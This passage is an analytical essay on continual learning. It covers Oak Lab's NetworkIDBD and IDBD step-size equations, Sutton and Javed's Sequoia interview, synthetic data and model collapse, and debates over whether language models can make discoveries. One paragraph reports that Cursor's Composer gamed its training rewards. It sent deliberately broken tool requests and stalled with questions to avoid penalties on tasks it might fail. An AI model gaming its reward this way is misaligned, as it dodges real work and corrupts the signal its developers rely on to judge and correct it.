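Oak Lab's post introduces NetworkIDBD, a version of the 1992 algorithm for neural networks. According to The Next Web, it assigns credit to the signals that predict something, and in Sutton and Javed's tests it learned the real pattern while gradient descent picked up the noise. The article gives no error rates and doesn't describe the networks, the data or the settings of the methods they compared. BetaKit repeats the website's claims about lower computing and energy needs but doesn't mention any tests.

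Neither outlet explains how the new algorithm extends the rule beyond one layer. The obvious way is to replace each input $x_i$ with $s_i$, the rate at which the network's output changes as weight $i$ changes. Backpropagation already computes it. In a plain weighted sum, $s_i$ is just the input, so the three equations stay as they were in 1992:

$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,s_i\,h_i$$

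$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,s_i$$

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i\,[1-\alpha_i s_i^2]^+ + \alpha_i\,\delta\,s_i$$

NetworkIDBD may use a more sophisticated method, and probably needs one, because the approximations get much worse in a deep network. The smallest such network has two weights in a row, so the output is the input times $u$ times $v$. If the input and both weights are 1, and $u$ has a step size of 0.4, an update to $u$ alone removes 40% of the error. If other learning then raises $v$ to 2, the gradient of $u$ doubles, and so does the effect of any change in $u$. The same step size now moves the output by 160% of the error. The 1992 derivation relies on each weight's effect being independent of the other weights, which is true in a weighted sum.

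An input to a weighted sum also keeps the same meaning. In a deep network, a hidden unit might respond to cold this week and to something else next week, after its incoming weights have changed. The step sizes of its outgoing weights would then reflect how useful the old feature was.

SwiftTD and FADE reduce these problems by working only on the last layer. The output is a weighted sum of that layer's inputs, so changing one weight doesn't alter the effect of another. But the layers below keep learning, so those inputs can still change in size and meaning. Most of the network is also still trained by ordinary methods. If NetworkIDBD also gives useful step sizes to the earlier layers, it is an advance on SwiftTD and FADE. Comparing it with a version limited to the last layer would show how much adapting the earlier layers' step sizes helps.

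A method that sets one step size per layer would be another useful comparison. *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (2025) describes one built on Adam. It estimates the largest safe step size for each layer from the noise in the gradients and how sharply the error curves. Periodically, it lowers a layer's step size if it is above this limit or, early in training, raises it if it is well below. This restored the ability to learn in every setup the researchers tried, and did better than resetting the network for each task. The method can't separate a lamp from a temperature sensor in the same layer, but it needs far fewer extra numbers.

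### Extra memory and the meta step size

IDBD stores three numbers for each weight (the weight itself, $\beta_i$ and $h_i$), while ordinary gradient descent stores only the weight. At four bytes per number, a trillion weights would take 12 terabytes instead of 4. Adam also stores three numbers per weight, so IDBD takes no more memory than the method developers already use for training. FADE would bring the total to five, and SwiftTD keeps several traces of its own.

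The comparison with Adam is less favorable after release. A language model's developer can discard Adam's extra numbers when training ends, but an agent that never stops learning has to keep its own for as long as it runs, which affects its power consumption. However, the agent doesn't need to store past experience.

The meta step size is a more awkward drawback. IDBD replaces one setting, $\alpha$, with another, $\theta$, and the right value of $\theta$ depends on the units. If the warehouse robot measured its braking distance in millimetres, its errors and traces would be ten times as large, and every change in $\beta_i$ would be a hundred times as large. A $\theta$ of 0.05 would have to become 0.0005 to give the same step sizes. Ramesh and colleagues show results for FADE with a meta step size of 0.01 on the 20-input problem and 2 on the network that imitated another network, a 200-fold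 difference.

Mahmood, Sutton and two colleagues addressed this in 2012 with Autostep, a variant of IDBD that rescales its own updates so that one value of $\theta$ works on many problems. Even without Autostep, a rough choice of $\theta$ may do less harm than a rough choice of $\alpha$. On the imitation task, FADE with a badly chosen starting decay rate reached an error of 0.0125, compared with 0.0360 for the same rate without adaptation. A good starting rate would have given 0.0073, so adaptation only partly made up for the bad choice.

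### From twenty inputs to a trillion weights

In the 1992 problem, each input either always matters or never does, whereas most real information matters only in some contexts. If the lamp flickered at random in the hall but gave a reliable warning of ice in the cold store, no single step size would suit it. A deep network could build a feature for "lamp on and cold", but then the quality of the features would matter as much as the step sizes. The inputs in the test problem are also independent of each other. Neighbouring pixels or words carry much of the same information, which makes it harder to tell which of them contributed to a good prediction.

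Success on small streaming problems may also be weak evidence about how today's large models train, because they average gradients over large shuffled batches. In a batch of 1,000 independent examples, the lamp's random contribution shrinks by a factor of about 32. Batching therefore already reduces the problem that IDBD solves, but it requires storing and shuffling data. An agent that learns from one moment at a time can't use such batches, so it should gain much more from selective credit assignment.

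It is still unknown how much learning the step sizes would help a large network. The 1992 method had 20 step sizes to learn, and the agent Oak Lab wants would have a trillion. The published numerical results come from weighted sums or from the last layers of fairly small networks, and Keen's difficulty in beating Adam is a reason for caution.

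## The Sequoia interview on why AI models stop learning, October 2026

Sutton and Javed argued at length against fixed weights on Sequoia Capital's podcast, before the firm invested in Oak Lab. The interviewers, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, kept raising things that AI products already do. Some of these are stronger counterexamples than the founders' answers suggest, and research from 2025 and 2026 provides others.

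### Memory without new weights

Sutton's starting point is that a language model doesn't learn while it runs, because its weights never change. He finds it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from such a system. On 3 December he made the same point at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Chinese outlet Huxiu reported that he called today's models "learned machines", not "learning machines".

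Huang objected that assistants save notes about her and learn from their context. If you correct an assistant on Monday and it gets the same thing right on Tuesday, you would probably say it had learned something. So Sutton's claim is right about the weights, but it is true of the whole product only if learning is defined as changing weights.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that keep their weights fixed and store lessons from feedback they get in use. On one block of 23 tasks, with four attempts at each, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 92 attempts without stored lessons and in 22 with the most helpful set. With two other sets, it succeeded in only 4 and 8. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 13 successes to 19 with its best set. Stored lessons can clearly help, but how much depends heavily on their content, and most attempts still failed.

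Notes also take up room in the context. An assistant that added 500 tokens a day would fill a 128,000-token context in about eight months. After that it would have to leave some notes out or compress them. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares ways of keeping a model up to date as new subjects arrive, facts change and an agent's past interactions pile up. Compressing the context made models more efficient but didn't much improve their ability to learn new tasks. Online reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, adapted best to changed facts, though noisy rewards easily disrupted it.

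That result favors Sutton and Javed. It is a little surprising, because a changed fact seems like something a note should handle. But the study concludes that only some changes in the world call for new weights.

Huang suggested a similar division, with shared skills in the weights and personal details in the context. Javed accepted that a system could use both, but said it must still be able to update its weights. To him, people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and relearn to walk by sight mainly show that the brain can discard something that has been true for 20 years.

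The example doesn't prove that a model with fixed weights couldn't do the same. Engineers could train a walking robot on thousands of simulated bodies, some without joint sensors, and the robot might then switch to its camera as soon as a sensor failed. But it would struggle if it lost something whose loss the engineers hadn't thought to simulate.

The amount of practice is a better argument for changing the weights. An hour of walking a day for two years, at 15 decisions a second, comes to about 39 million decisions. Even at one token per decision, that is about 300 times what a 128,000-token context can hold. A system needs to compress that much experience, and weights are good at storing skills compactly.

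### Cursor's updates every five hours

Huang's best counterexample was Tab, the model that suggests code in Cursor's editor, because its weights change with use. Javed immediately agreed and added Cursor's coding agent, Composer, so "never" was an overstatement.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor updates its Composer model. The company collects billions of tokens from people using the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. It then calculates how to adjust all the weights, runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

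Updated versions of Composer 1.5 did slightly better in a comparison between randomly chosen groups of users. The agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster.

Javed complained that nobody can teach their own copy anything this way without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. Jackson and colleagues confirm that the method needs many users, because the rewards are so noisy that they need large batches to see any progress. They are looking at versions for particular organisations, which would mean fewer people sharing each model but still wouldn't give each person a separate one.

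The model also learned things Cursor didn't want. At first, the company threw out examples in which Composer made an invalid request to one of its tools, such as a file reader. Composer learned to send broken requests on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

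### Weights that change as the model reads

Test-time training goes further than Cursor's method, because the model updates its weights while it is reading a single text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), by researchers at the Astera Institute, NVIDIA and three Californian universities, treats reading a long document as a continual learning problem. The text supplies the right answers, since each token tells the model whether its last prediction was correct. In simplified form, the model makes this update as it goes:

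$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

Here $W_{t-1}$ are the weights before token $t$, $\ell_t$ is the error in predicting that token, and $\eta$ is the step size. The model stores what it has read in its weights, so it relies less on looking back at the text.

Ordinary gradient descent would usually give poor results here, so the researchers also changed the training beforehand. Normal pre-training looks for weights that predict well as they are. Their version looks for starting weights $W_0$ that lead to a low total error when the model keeps updating them:

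$$\min_{W_0}\ \sum_t \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

This is meta-learning, or learning how to learn. A set of starting weights can do slightly worse on the first page and still do better overall if it lets the model learn the rest of the book quickly.

A standard language model with full attention compares every new token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. With test-time training, the work per token stays constant. At 128,000 tokens, the new model was 2.7 times as fast as a full-attention model on the same NVIDIA H100 chip, and its prediction error was lower.

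This blurs Huang and Javed's distinction between context and weights, because the context goes into the weights. It also shows that a language model can learn usefully from one stream of text, without many users. But in the experiments, the model reads one long text at a time. An agent that works for years also has to keep what it learned from last month's texts, which is a harder problem.

### Synthetic data and simulators

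In its report on the interview, The Next Web cites a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that developers will run out of public human text to train on, roughly 300 trillion tokens, sometime between 2026 and 2032. One response is synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program generates. Huang asked whether synthetic data was a general method that makes use of computation, as "The Bitter Lesson" recommends. Sutton said no and called it "just a big mistake".

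Sutton and Javed objected to synthetic data for different reasons. Sutton said it comes from a small program, so it describes a small world and gets the real one wrong. He cares what other people are thinking, for example, but no program can generate data on that. Javed said people have to decide which synthetic data is good, and he asked who would generate it if the engineers at the big labs all went on holiday.

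Huang replied that developers could use the error to choose a dataset. A developer can train one copy of a model on each dataset and keep the dataset that lowers the error most on real examples. Javed answered that a person still has to come up with the datasets. But a program can propose those too. People would still have to choose the test, but they also choose the reward for Sutton's agents, so this use of human judgement can't be what separates synthetic data from experience.

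#### The drone that navigates by echoes

Javed's example is a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. He argued that a developer could generate good training data for it only after experts had worked out how such a drone should fly. The drone itself could learn from its own flights. He said even synthetic data covering 50 universes wouldn't help until humans had solved the problem.

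That is true if synthetic data means examples of the right action. A simulator is different, because its designers only need to know how sound bounces off walls and how the drone responds to its motors. The drone can then find a way to fly by trial and error, without anyone knowing the answer in advance. So the example supports learning from trial and error, but the trials don't all have to happen in the real world.

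A simulator will still get some details wrong, such as the friction and wear in a robot's motors that Sutton mentioned. Engineers can correct many of these errors, as they do for self-driving cars, but Javed asked whether the only problems worth solving are those for which someone can hire a large team to do so. Javed's question is a good objection to relying on this method for everything, but a company with a valuable problem and enough engineers can reasonably ignore it.

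Cursor's experience fits Sutton's remark about other people's minds. Jackson and colleagues say that simulated coding environments have worked very well, since a computer is much easier to reproduce than the physical world a robot moves in, but that the user is the hardest part to simulate. They prefer real users for that reason, though they had already trained Composer in simulation before it interacted with any.

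#### What happens when models train on their own output

There is also evidence that synthetic data can make a model worse. The Next Web cites a 2024 study in *Nature* in which Ilia Shumailov and others found that models deteriorate when each generation trains on the output of the last, an effect called model collapse.

To see why this happens, suppose the warehouse robot fits a bell curve to 100 measured braking distances and throws the measurements away. It then draws 100 made-up distances from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. Each new curve is slightly too narrow on average, because 100 samples rarely include enough of the extremes. The expected variance, a measure of spread, falls by 1% each time, so only about 37% remains after 100 rounds. The robot gradually loses the rare, very long stops, which are the ones that cause collisions.

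If the robot had kept the real measurements and added the made-up ones, the real ones would have limited the damage. According to The Next Web, Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and others found the same with trained models, which collapsed when synthetic data replaced human data but not when the two accumulated together.

Developers already use synthetic data on a large scale. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and NVIDIA has released a synthetic dataset of about 10 trillion tokens for pre-training. Synthetic data is most useful in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Calling it "a big mistake" is therefore too strong. Sutton has a better case on subjects where answers can be checked only against the world, since generating more examples adds no information about it.

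### Whether the gap is algorithmic

Huang asked whether continual learning was held back by algorithms or by practical matters such as infrastructure and data privacy. After all, she said, a developer could already update a model's weights from each conversation. Javed answered that it was "absolutely an algorithmic gap". He said that updating a whole model on one example damages everything it knew before. Cursor avoids this with its large batches, but most uses of AI have only a single stream of data.

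*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests a small version of this problem. The researchers taught open Qwen3 models twenty facts, one after another, and checked whether each model could still use the earlier ones. Later facts interfered with earlier ones. But a model that had stopped using a fact in its answers sometimes still gave that fact a higher probability than it had before learning it, so at least some of the knowledge remained.

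The researchers also found that, with every training method they tried, repeating the same sentence taught a model to recite it, while varied examples made the model better at answering questions it hadn't seen. Needing varied examples is a problem for an agent that sees each moment once, because it may not encounter a fact in more than one form.

#### Changing only a few numbers

Forgetting depends on how far an update moves the model, as a 2025 study by Shenfeld and others found, so one remedy is to move it less. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction:

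$$W' = W + BA$$

$W$ is a table of weights in one layer. If it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 16.8 million numbers. $B$ could have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying $B$ by $A$ gives a correction for every weight in $W$, but the developer trains only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. A 2024 study by Biderman and others found that training this way reduces forgetting.

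LoRA could also help with Javed's complaint about sharing a model with everyone else. A company can keep one copy of $W$ and a small $A$ and $B$ for each customer, so one customer's corrections won't change the model for anyone else.

Huang asked whether changing a small number of weights would be enough. Sutton replied that training had created and organised many concepts, and that this process should continue. LoRA is a promising way to add a fact or a preference, but it doesn't fully resolve Sutton's concern because a small correction limits how much the network can reorganise itself.

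#### Learning from a stream with replay

*CLaaS* (2026), short for continual learning as a service, updates a language model from experience it gathers in use. Its training setup takes one step of interaction at a time, which is close to the single stream Javed describes. To limit forgetting, it stores this experience and trains on it again during later updates. This is the obvious engineering answer to the problem Javed raises, but his company, Oak Lab, wants to do without stored data.

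Kris De Asis, who studied under Sutton and spoke alongside him at Tsinghua, argued against replay with the example of a penguin whose wing is on fire. The penguin draws a random memory, recalls that yesterday's fishing was fun, and goes fishing again. He said that streaming learning had matched SAC, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that uses replay, with about 1/140 of the computation.

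He was less strict when someone asked whether more computing power would help. He said an agent could learn from each moment as it happens and also keep some experience for later training, and he described pure streaming as an extreme setting they had chosen for research. He also acknowledged that single examples are noisy and that a batch averages out some of the noise. On this view, a system like CLaaS and an Oak Lab agent could end up fairly similar.

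#### The cost of changing a tested model

Better algorithms wouldn't remove every obstacle. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is losing certification, not the computing time it takes. After a developer releases a model, other people test it, try to break it and build software around it, and sometimes an outside body approves it. That work applies to one particular set of weights, so any update puts it in doubt.

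The proposed solution relies on how developers compress models. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, so many slightly different weights share the same code. If the codes stood for steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.30 could rise to 0.34 and the file would still record 0.3. The method allows only weight changes that leave the released file the same, and the paper includes a proof that training can't make any others.

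This is clever, but the file matters to people only as a stand-in for the model's answers. If the small changes can teach the model something, they can also change its answers, and the old tests didn't cover the new answers. Someone still has to decide how much the model can change before it needs testing again.

Sutton said that a language model's knowledge stays correct because people check it during post-training and then freeze it. His greatest ambition is a mind that keeps changing and still settles "back into a good place" without outside help. If he succeeded, an algorithm would do much of the testing. Until then, a company that updates a model while it is in use needs something like Cursor's test suite, and "absolutely" overstates how much of the gap is algorithmic.

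### Starting again with a new model

Javed thinks Oak Lab's algorithms could help companies that are scaling up language models, but only if those companies train new models from scratch, so that the models learn how to learn during training. He said many researchers explored learning to learn between 2016 and 2018 using a collection of separate problems, whereas he wants it to work from a single stream of experience.

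The test-time training results support part of Javed's claim, because that model also needed special preparation before it could learn well in use. But Cursor kept improving a model that was already in use, and the Qwen3 experiments began with existing models. Javed's claim is therefore about his own methods, and even about those he may be too pessimistic.

The equations of IDBD, the 1992 algorithm behind Oak Lab's first post, don't require random starting weights. A developer could take a trained model, give every weight the same small step size, and let the algorithm adjust the step sizes on a mixture of old and new data. Weights that the old knowledge depended on would tend to get smaller step sizes if changing them made the predictions worse. This might not work as well as starting from scratch, because the model's features would have developed without any pressure to make later learning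 easy. But it would be far cheaper to try, and a failure would be useful evidence for Javed's position.

Sutton said in the same interview that future developers will copy a trained agent and let it continue learning, instead of spending "zillions of dollars" to retrain it from the internet. He and Javed can both be right if someone pays to train the first agent. Oak Lab would have to raise that money or persuade a bigger company to pay.

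### Whether big labs can afford to get worse first

Javed doesn't expect the big labs to take that risk. He thinks they are too "locked into a product" to accept worse results for a while.

Cursor's process fits this description, since the company won't release a version that does significantly worse on its tests. A method that gave bad results for six months before improving would fail the first test. But a company can also train an experimental model separately while it keeps selling the old one. It pays for the extra computing and staff, and its customers never see the bad results.

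Test-time training also suggests that a new approach doesn't have to start with worse results. On long texts, it had lower error and ran faster than full attention, in a project that included researchers from NVIDIA. Javed could reply that it avoided worse early results because it was a small change that kept pre-training and gradient descent. His own proposal also has to give up replay and large batches, so its early results may well be worse.

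## The dispute over whether language models can discover, 2025 to 2026

Sutton's other complaint about language models is that a system can't discover anything new if it learns only by imitating people. He has argued this publicly since April 2025. AI has since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, which is a serious test of his argument.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they argue that a system needs another source of data to get beyond what people know, because new theorems and technologies aren't in any existing text. They also think that the useful human data in mathematics, programming and science is running out. They propose that agents learn from their own experience instead.

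Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs in a formal language a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert who only reads an odd cake recipe might give it 3 out of 10, while the people who eat the cake would give it 9. An agent that learns from the expert's score will avoid a recipe that people enjoy. Silver and Sutton call the eaters' score a grounded reward. They suggest that a user could name a broad goal, such as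 getting fitter, and a neural network could turn it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would adjust the reward if the user was unhappy with the results.

They wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation, but in July 2026 Sutton called current deep learning "weak and inefficient". In a footnote, they counted adapting to feedback in the context as reinforcement learning, even if the model's weights don't change. By that definition, a language model that changes its approach after a failed attempt is already learning by trial and error.

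### Goals and ground truth

In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with Sutton, *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (LLM stands for large language model). Sutton said that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that he likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because predicting the tokens doesn't influence which ones arrive.

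He also said that language models have no ground truth against which to check a belief. The warehouse robot predicts its braking distance, brakes, and measures how far it went. According to Sutton, nothing defines the right thing for a language model to say to a user. He concluded that such a model can't have prior knowledge, since prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth.

Patel pointed out that you can ask a model what the user will say next. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the user said something else, meaning that it wouldn't change as a result. Patel made the good point that models often start a maths problem one way, abandon that approach as wrong and start again. That is a change in response to something unexpected, though it lasts only as long as the context. Sutton mostly repeated his point.

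His distinction between predicting people and predicting the world is also less sharp than he makes it. Suppose a training text contains the words "She let go of the glass and it". A model that gives a high probability to "fell" has learned something about glasses as well as about how people write. But people leave a lot out and get some things wrong, and the model can't drop a glass to check.

Patel agreed that learning from experience will use most of the computing power in future, but he thought an agent should start with imitation. An agent has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from reward, and imitation makes it good enough to do that. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. If an agent with random weights would succeed once in a billion attempts, its chance over the same 1,000 attempts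 is about one in a million.

Sutton answered with the argument of "The Bitter Lesson". He said that starting from human knowledge has in practice "always turned out to be bad" because researchers get locked into it. AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games, did beat AlphaGo, which was first trained on them. But Sutton admitted he was speculating about the reason, and his explanation is about researchers' psychology, so it doesn't show that human text is a bad starting point for a network.

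Earlier in the interview, Patel asked about the model that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton said that mathematics is different, and accepted that a system there can have a goal: finding the proof. So his "no goal" argument applies to pre-training, but not to all the reinforcement learning that developers do afterwards.

### How children and squirrels learn

Patel and Sutton disagreed most sharply over Patel's claim that children begin by imitating people. Sutton replied that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them examples of the right movements. He said that supervised learning, in which the learner receives the correct output for each input, doesn't happen in nature. He described school as a recent exception and said that squirrels learn without it. He thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence,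 and that language is "just a small veneer on the surface".

Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on how culture accumulates. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes a long series of steps, from making bait to preparing the meat without poisoning anyone, and nobody could work them all out by reasoning, so young people have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but considered such copying a small addition to learning by prediction and by trial and error.

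They seem to mean different things by imitation. A child who hears her mother speak learns what sound to aim for, but not how to move her tongue to make it. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed gave a good argument that hearing couldn't teach her this. If he moved his mouth and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", he said, a very different sound would come out. Zebra finches learn in both ways. A young male memorises an adult's song, then practises for weeks, finding the movements himself, until his own song matches it.

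A squirrel can't learn to jump from examples, but that's no reason to expect the method to fail for text. A language model's output is text, and so are the examples it learns from. It has no muscle movements to work out, so a worked solution in its training data contains the right output.

### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied within a week in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025). He found it amusing that Sutton doubted language models, since many people who build them treat his essay "The Bitter Lesson" almost as scripture. But he agreed with a lot of the criticism. He accepted that animals don't do supervised learning, because no animal directly controls another's movements, and that people shape language models at every stage, by writing the text, choosing the examples for fine-tuning, and selecting the tasks for reinforcement learning. Nobody has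 an algorithm that you could release into the world to learn from experience alone.

Karpathy doubts the two usual reasons for thinking such an algorithm is possible, AlphaZero and animals. AlphaZero learned in the closed, simple world of Go, which he compares to a harder version of noughts and crosses. Animals don't start from nothing, because evolution has prepared their brains. A baby zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it could never do if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random. AI developers can't rerun evolution, so they use the internet to set the initial weights. Karpathy calls this pre-training "our crappy evolution". Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, as it now does at all the leading labs.

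Karpathy calls the result a ghost, an imperfect copy of humanity made from its documents. Further training might make ghosts more like animals, or they might remain as different from animals as planes are from birds and still be very useful. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy*, quotes his remark to Patel in October 2025 that developers should make ghosts a bit more animal-like.

The comparison with evolution has limits. A mammal's genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits to store, so the whole genome would fit in 750 megabytes. A trillion weights at 2 bytes each take up 2 terabytes, more than 2,600 times as much. The zebra's genome must therefore contain something much more compact than a list of its brain's connections, such as rules for how the brain should grow and learn. That gives Sutton some reason to hope that a short program could replace pre-training,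 but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the zebra's rules.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thought Sutton's research direction was reasonable but called some of his claims about language models absurd (*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*). He accused Sutton of essentialism, which here means insisting that a model can't do something because it lacks some essential property, even after people have shown it doing so. One of his readers added that under McCarthy's definition of intelligence, a system's goals needn't be its own, because an intelligent servant pursues someone else's goals.

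The accusation seems fair for Sutton's argument about goals, which depends heavily on how he defines "goal". His next argument was easier to test.

### The June 2026 speech

In June 2026 Sutton gave a speech called "AI Creativity and Discovery". Judging from The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, the argument goes like this:

1. A generative model learns from examples and produces outputs that resemble them.
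2. When an output is good, the examples usually deserve the credit. When it is truly new, it goes beyond the examples, and nothing ensures that it is any good.
3. Discovery requires variation (producing different options), evaluation (testing them) and selective retention (keeping the ones that work).
4. An ordinary generative model produces variation but doesn't evaluate its outputs while it runs.
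5. It therefore can't select its good new ideas, and loses them.

Sutton illustrated the second step with an old joke about a paper whose good parts aren't novel and whose novel parts aren't good.

Sutton finds the three parts of discovery in evolution, the scientific method, planning, search and reinforcement learning. They are also in his group's continual backpropagation, which creates random units, scores their usefulness and keeps the useful ones.

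Suppose a generative model suggests 1,000 new routes for the warehouse robot, and one of them would save ten minutes a day. The manager will almost certainly miss it if she picks a route at random, but she'll find it if she times them all. The suggestions are the same in both cases, so the timing accounts for the difference.

The evaluation can come from a person, such as a user who picks the best of four generated pictures, or from a clear goal, such as checkmate, a valid proof or a program that passes its tests. Sutton said that systems with this kind of check are already "capable of true creativity and true discovery". His examples were AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaProof, AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), the racing-game agent GT Sophy and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Sutton was criticizing models that produce an answer without testing it. He can't have been arguing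 against language models as such, because Claude Code runs on one.

The second step is too strong. A model that has learned to add can correctly add 4,817,223 and 9,350,648 to get 14,167,871, even if nobody has ever written that sum down. It can produce this new answer because it learned a rule and not just a set of examples. Sutton could reply that new sums aren't discoveries, but he would then need to say how new something has to be to count as a discovery.

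### The problem with AlphaFold

Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, objected to the speech, citing AlphaFold. AlphaFold is a difficult example for Sutton because it learned by supervised learning. Its developers trained it to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, using proteins whose shapes laboratories had already measured. It received no reward and ran no experiments, yet it has correctly predicted the shapes of many proteins that nobody had measured. If that counts as discovery, a system can make discoveries through supervised learning.

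AlphaFold evaluates its outputs by giving a confidence score to each part of a predicted shape, and its developers selected its more confident predictions as extra training data. It learned to produce those scores by supervised learning also, from the differences between its predictions and the measured shapes. If Sutton cited the scores in his defence, he would have to concede that supervised learning can provide evaluation.

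He could also take AlphaFold off his list and say it applies known regularities to new cases. That would be consistent, but it would exclude work that won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and that most people would call scientific discovery.

His claim is stronger as a claim about where evaluation stops being reliable. AlphaFold's confidence scores are useful because most new proteins resemble measured ones in important ways. For a protein unlike any of those, a high score might be wrong, and only a laboratory test could show whether it was.

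### Three results in mathematics

The year's results in mathematics are a harder test, because people had tried and failed to solve these problems for decades.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points give four such pairs if they are the corners of a unit square, and five if they form two unit equilateral triangles that share a side. He conjectured that for large numbers of points, the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

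By July Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about rules that use polynomials to turn one set of numbers into another. One such rule is

$$(x,\,y) \rightarrow (x,\; y + x^2)$$

You can undo this rule by subtracting $x^2$. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks the space around each point, and for this rule it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial rule's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial rule undoes it. A counterexample needs a constant non-zero determinant and two different starting points that end up in the same place, because no rule can send that place back to both.

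Anyone with the formula can check both properties. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. This counts against Sutton's joke. Mathematicians had been able to evaluate candidates for more than 80 years but lacked a good one. AI helped to supply one that was both novel and good, and it is highly unlikely to have done so by testing random formulas.

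On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)). The proof also covers a generalisation to a family of related functions.

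Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checkers. Williams adds that on the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem about fluid flow, which was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

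### The narrow claim and the broad one

These results refute the broad claim that language models can't contribute to real discovery, but not the narrow claim that a model trained only by supervised learning can't discover things. Today's leading models have also had a lot of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they often work with tools that check their results.

In some ways, the results fit the June speech well. Lean is an excellent evaluator, and each proof came from a search that could reject bad ideas. In the Riemann case, Alpöge also did some of the evaluation by deciding which direction looked promising. The nine mathematicians checked OpenAI's proof after the model had produced it, so their checking can't explain how the model found it. Much of the evaluation during the search presumably took place in the model's reasoning, as it tried approaches and rejected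 those that failed.

But the results also support Patel. In mathematics at least, these models, which started with human text and then went through reinforcement learning, have proved things no human had been able to prove. Sutton expects starting with human text to hold models back, and he and Silver had warned that methods based on human data can't get beyond existing human knowledge.

A fairly simple experiment could test the narrow claim. Researchers could let a model that has had only pre-training make millions of attempts at an open problem, and use Lean to check them. If it succeeded, outside evaluation would be enough, and the model wouldn't need reinforcement learning. They could also give a fully trained model one attempt, without tools or intermediate reasoning. If it still found new proofs regularly, evaluation at run time would matter much less than Sutton thinks.

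### A known model of each step

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton explained why he doesn't see mathematics as a counterexample. The effect of a move in Go is known, and Lean gives the exact state of a mathematical proof after each step, so the system already has a transition model and only has to plan with it. He thinks the field can't yet build systems that learn the model as well. He had drawn the same distinction before the results of 2026, when he told Patel that an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world, while mathematics is more like standard planning.

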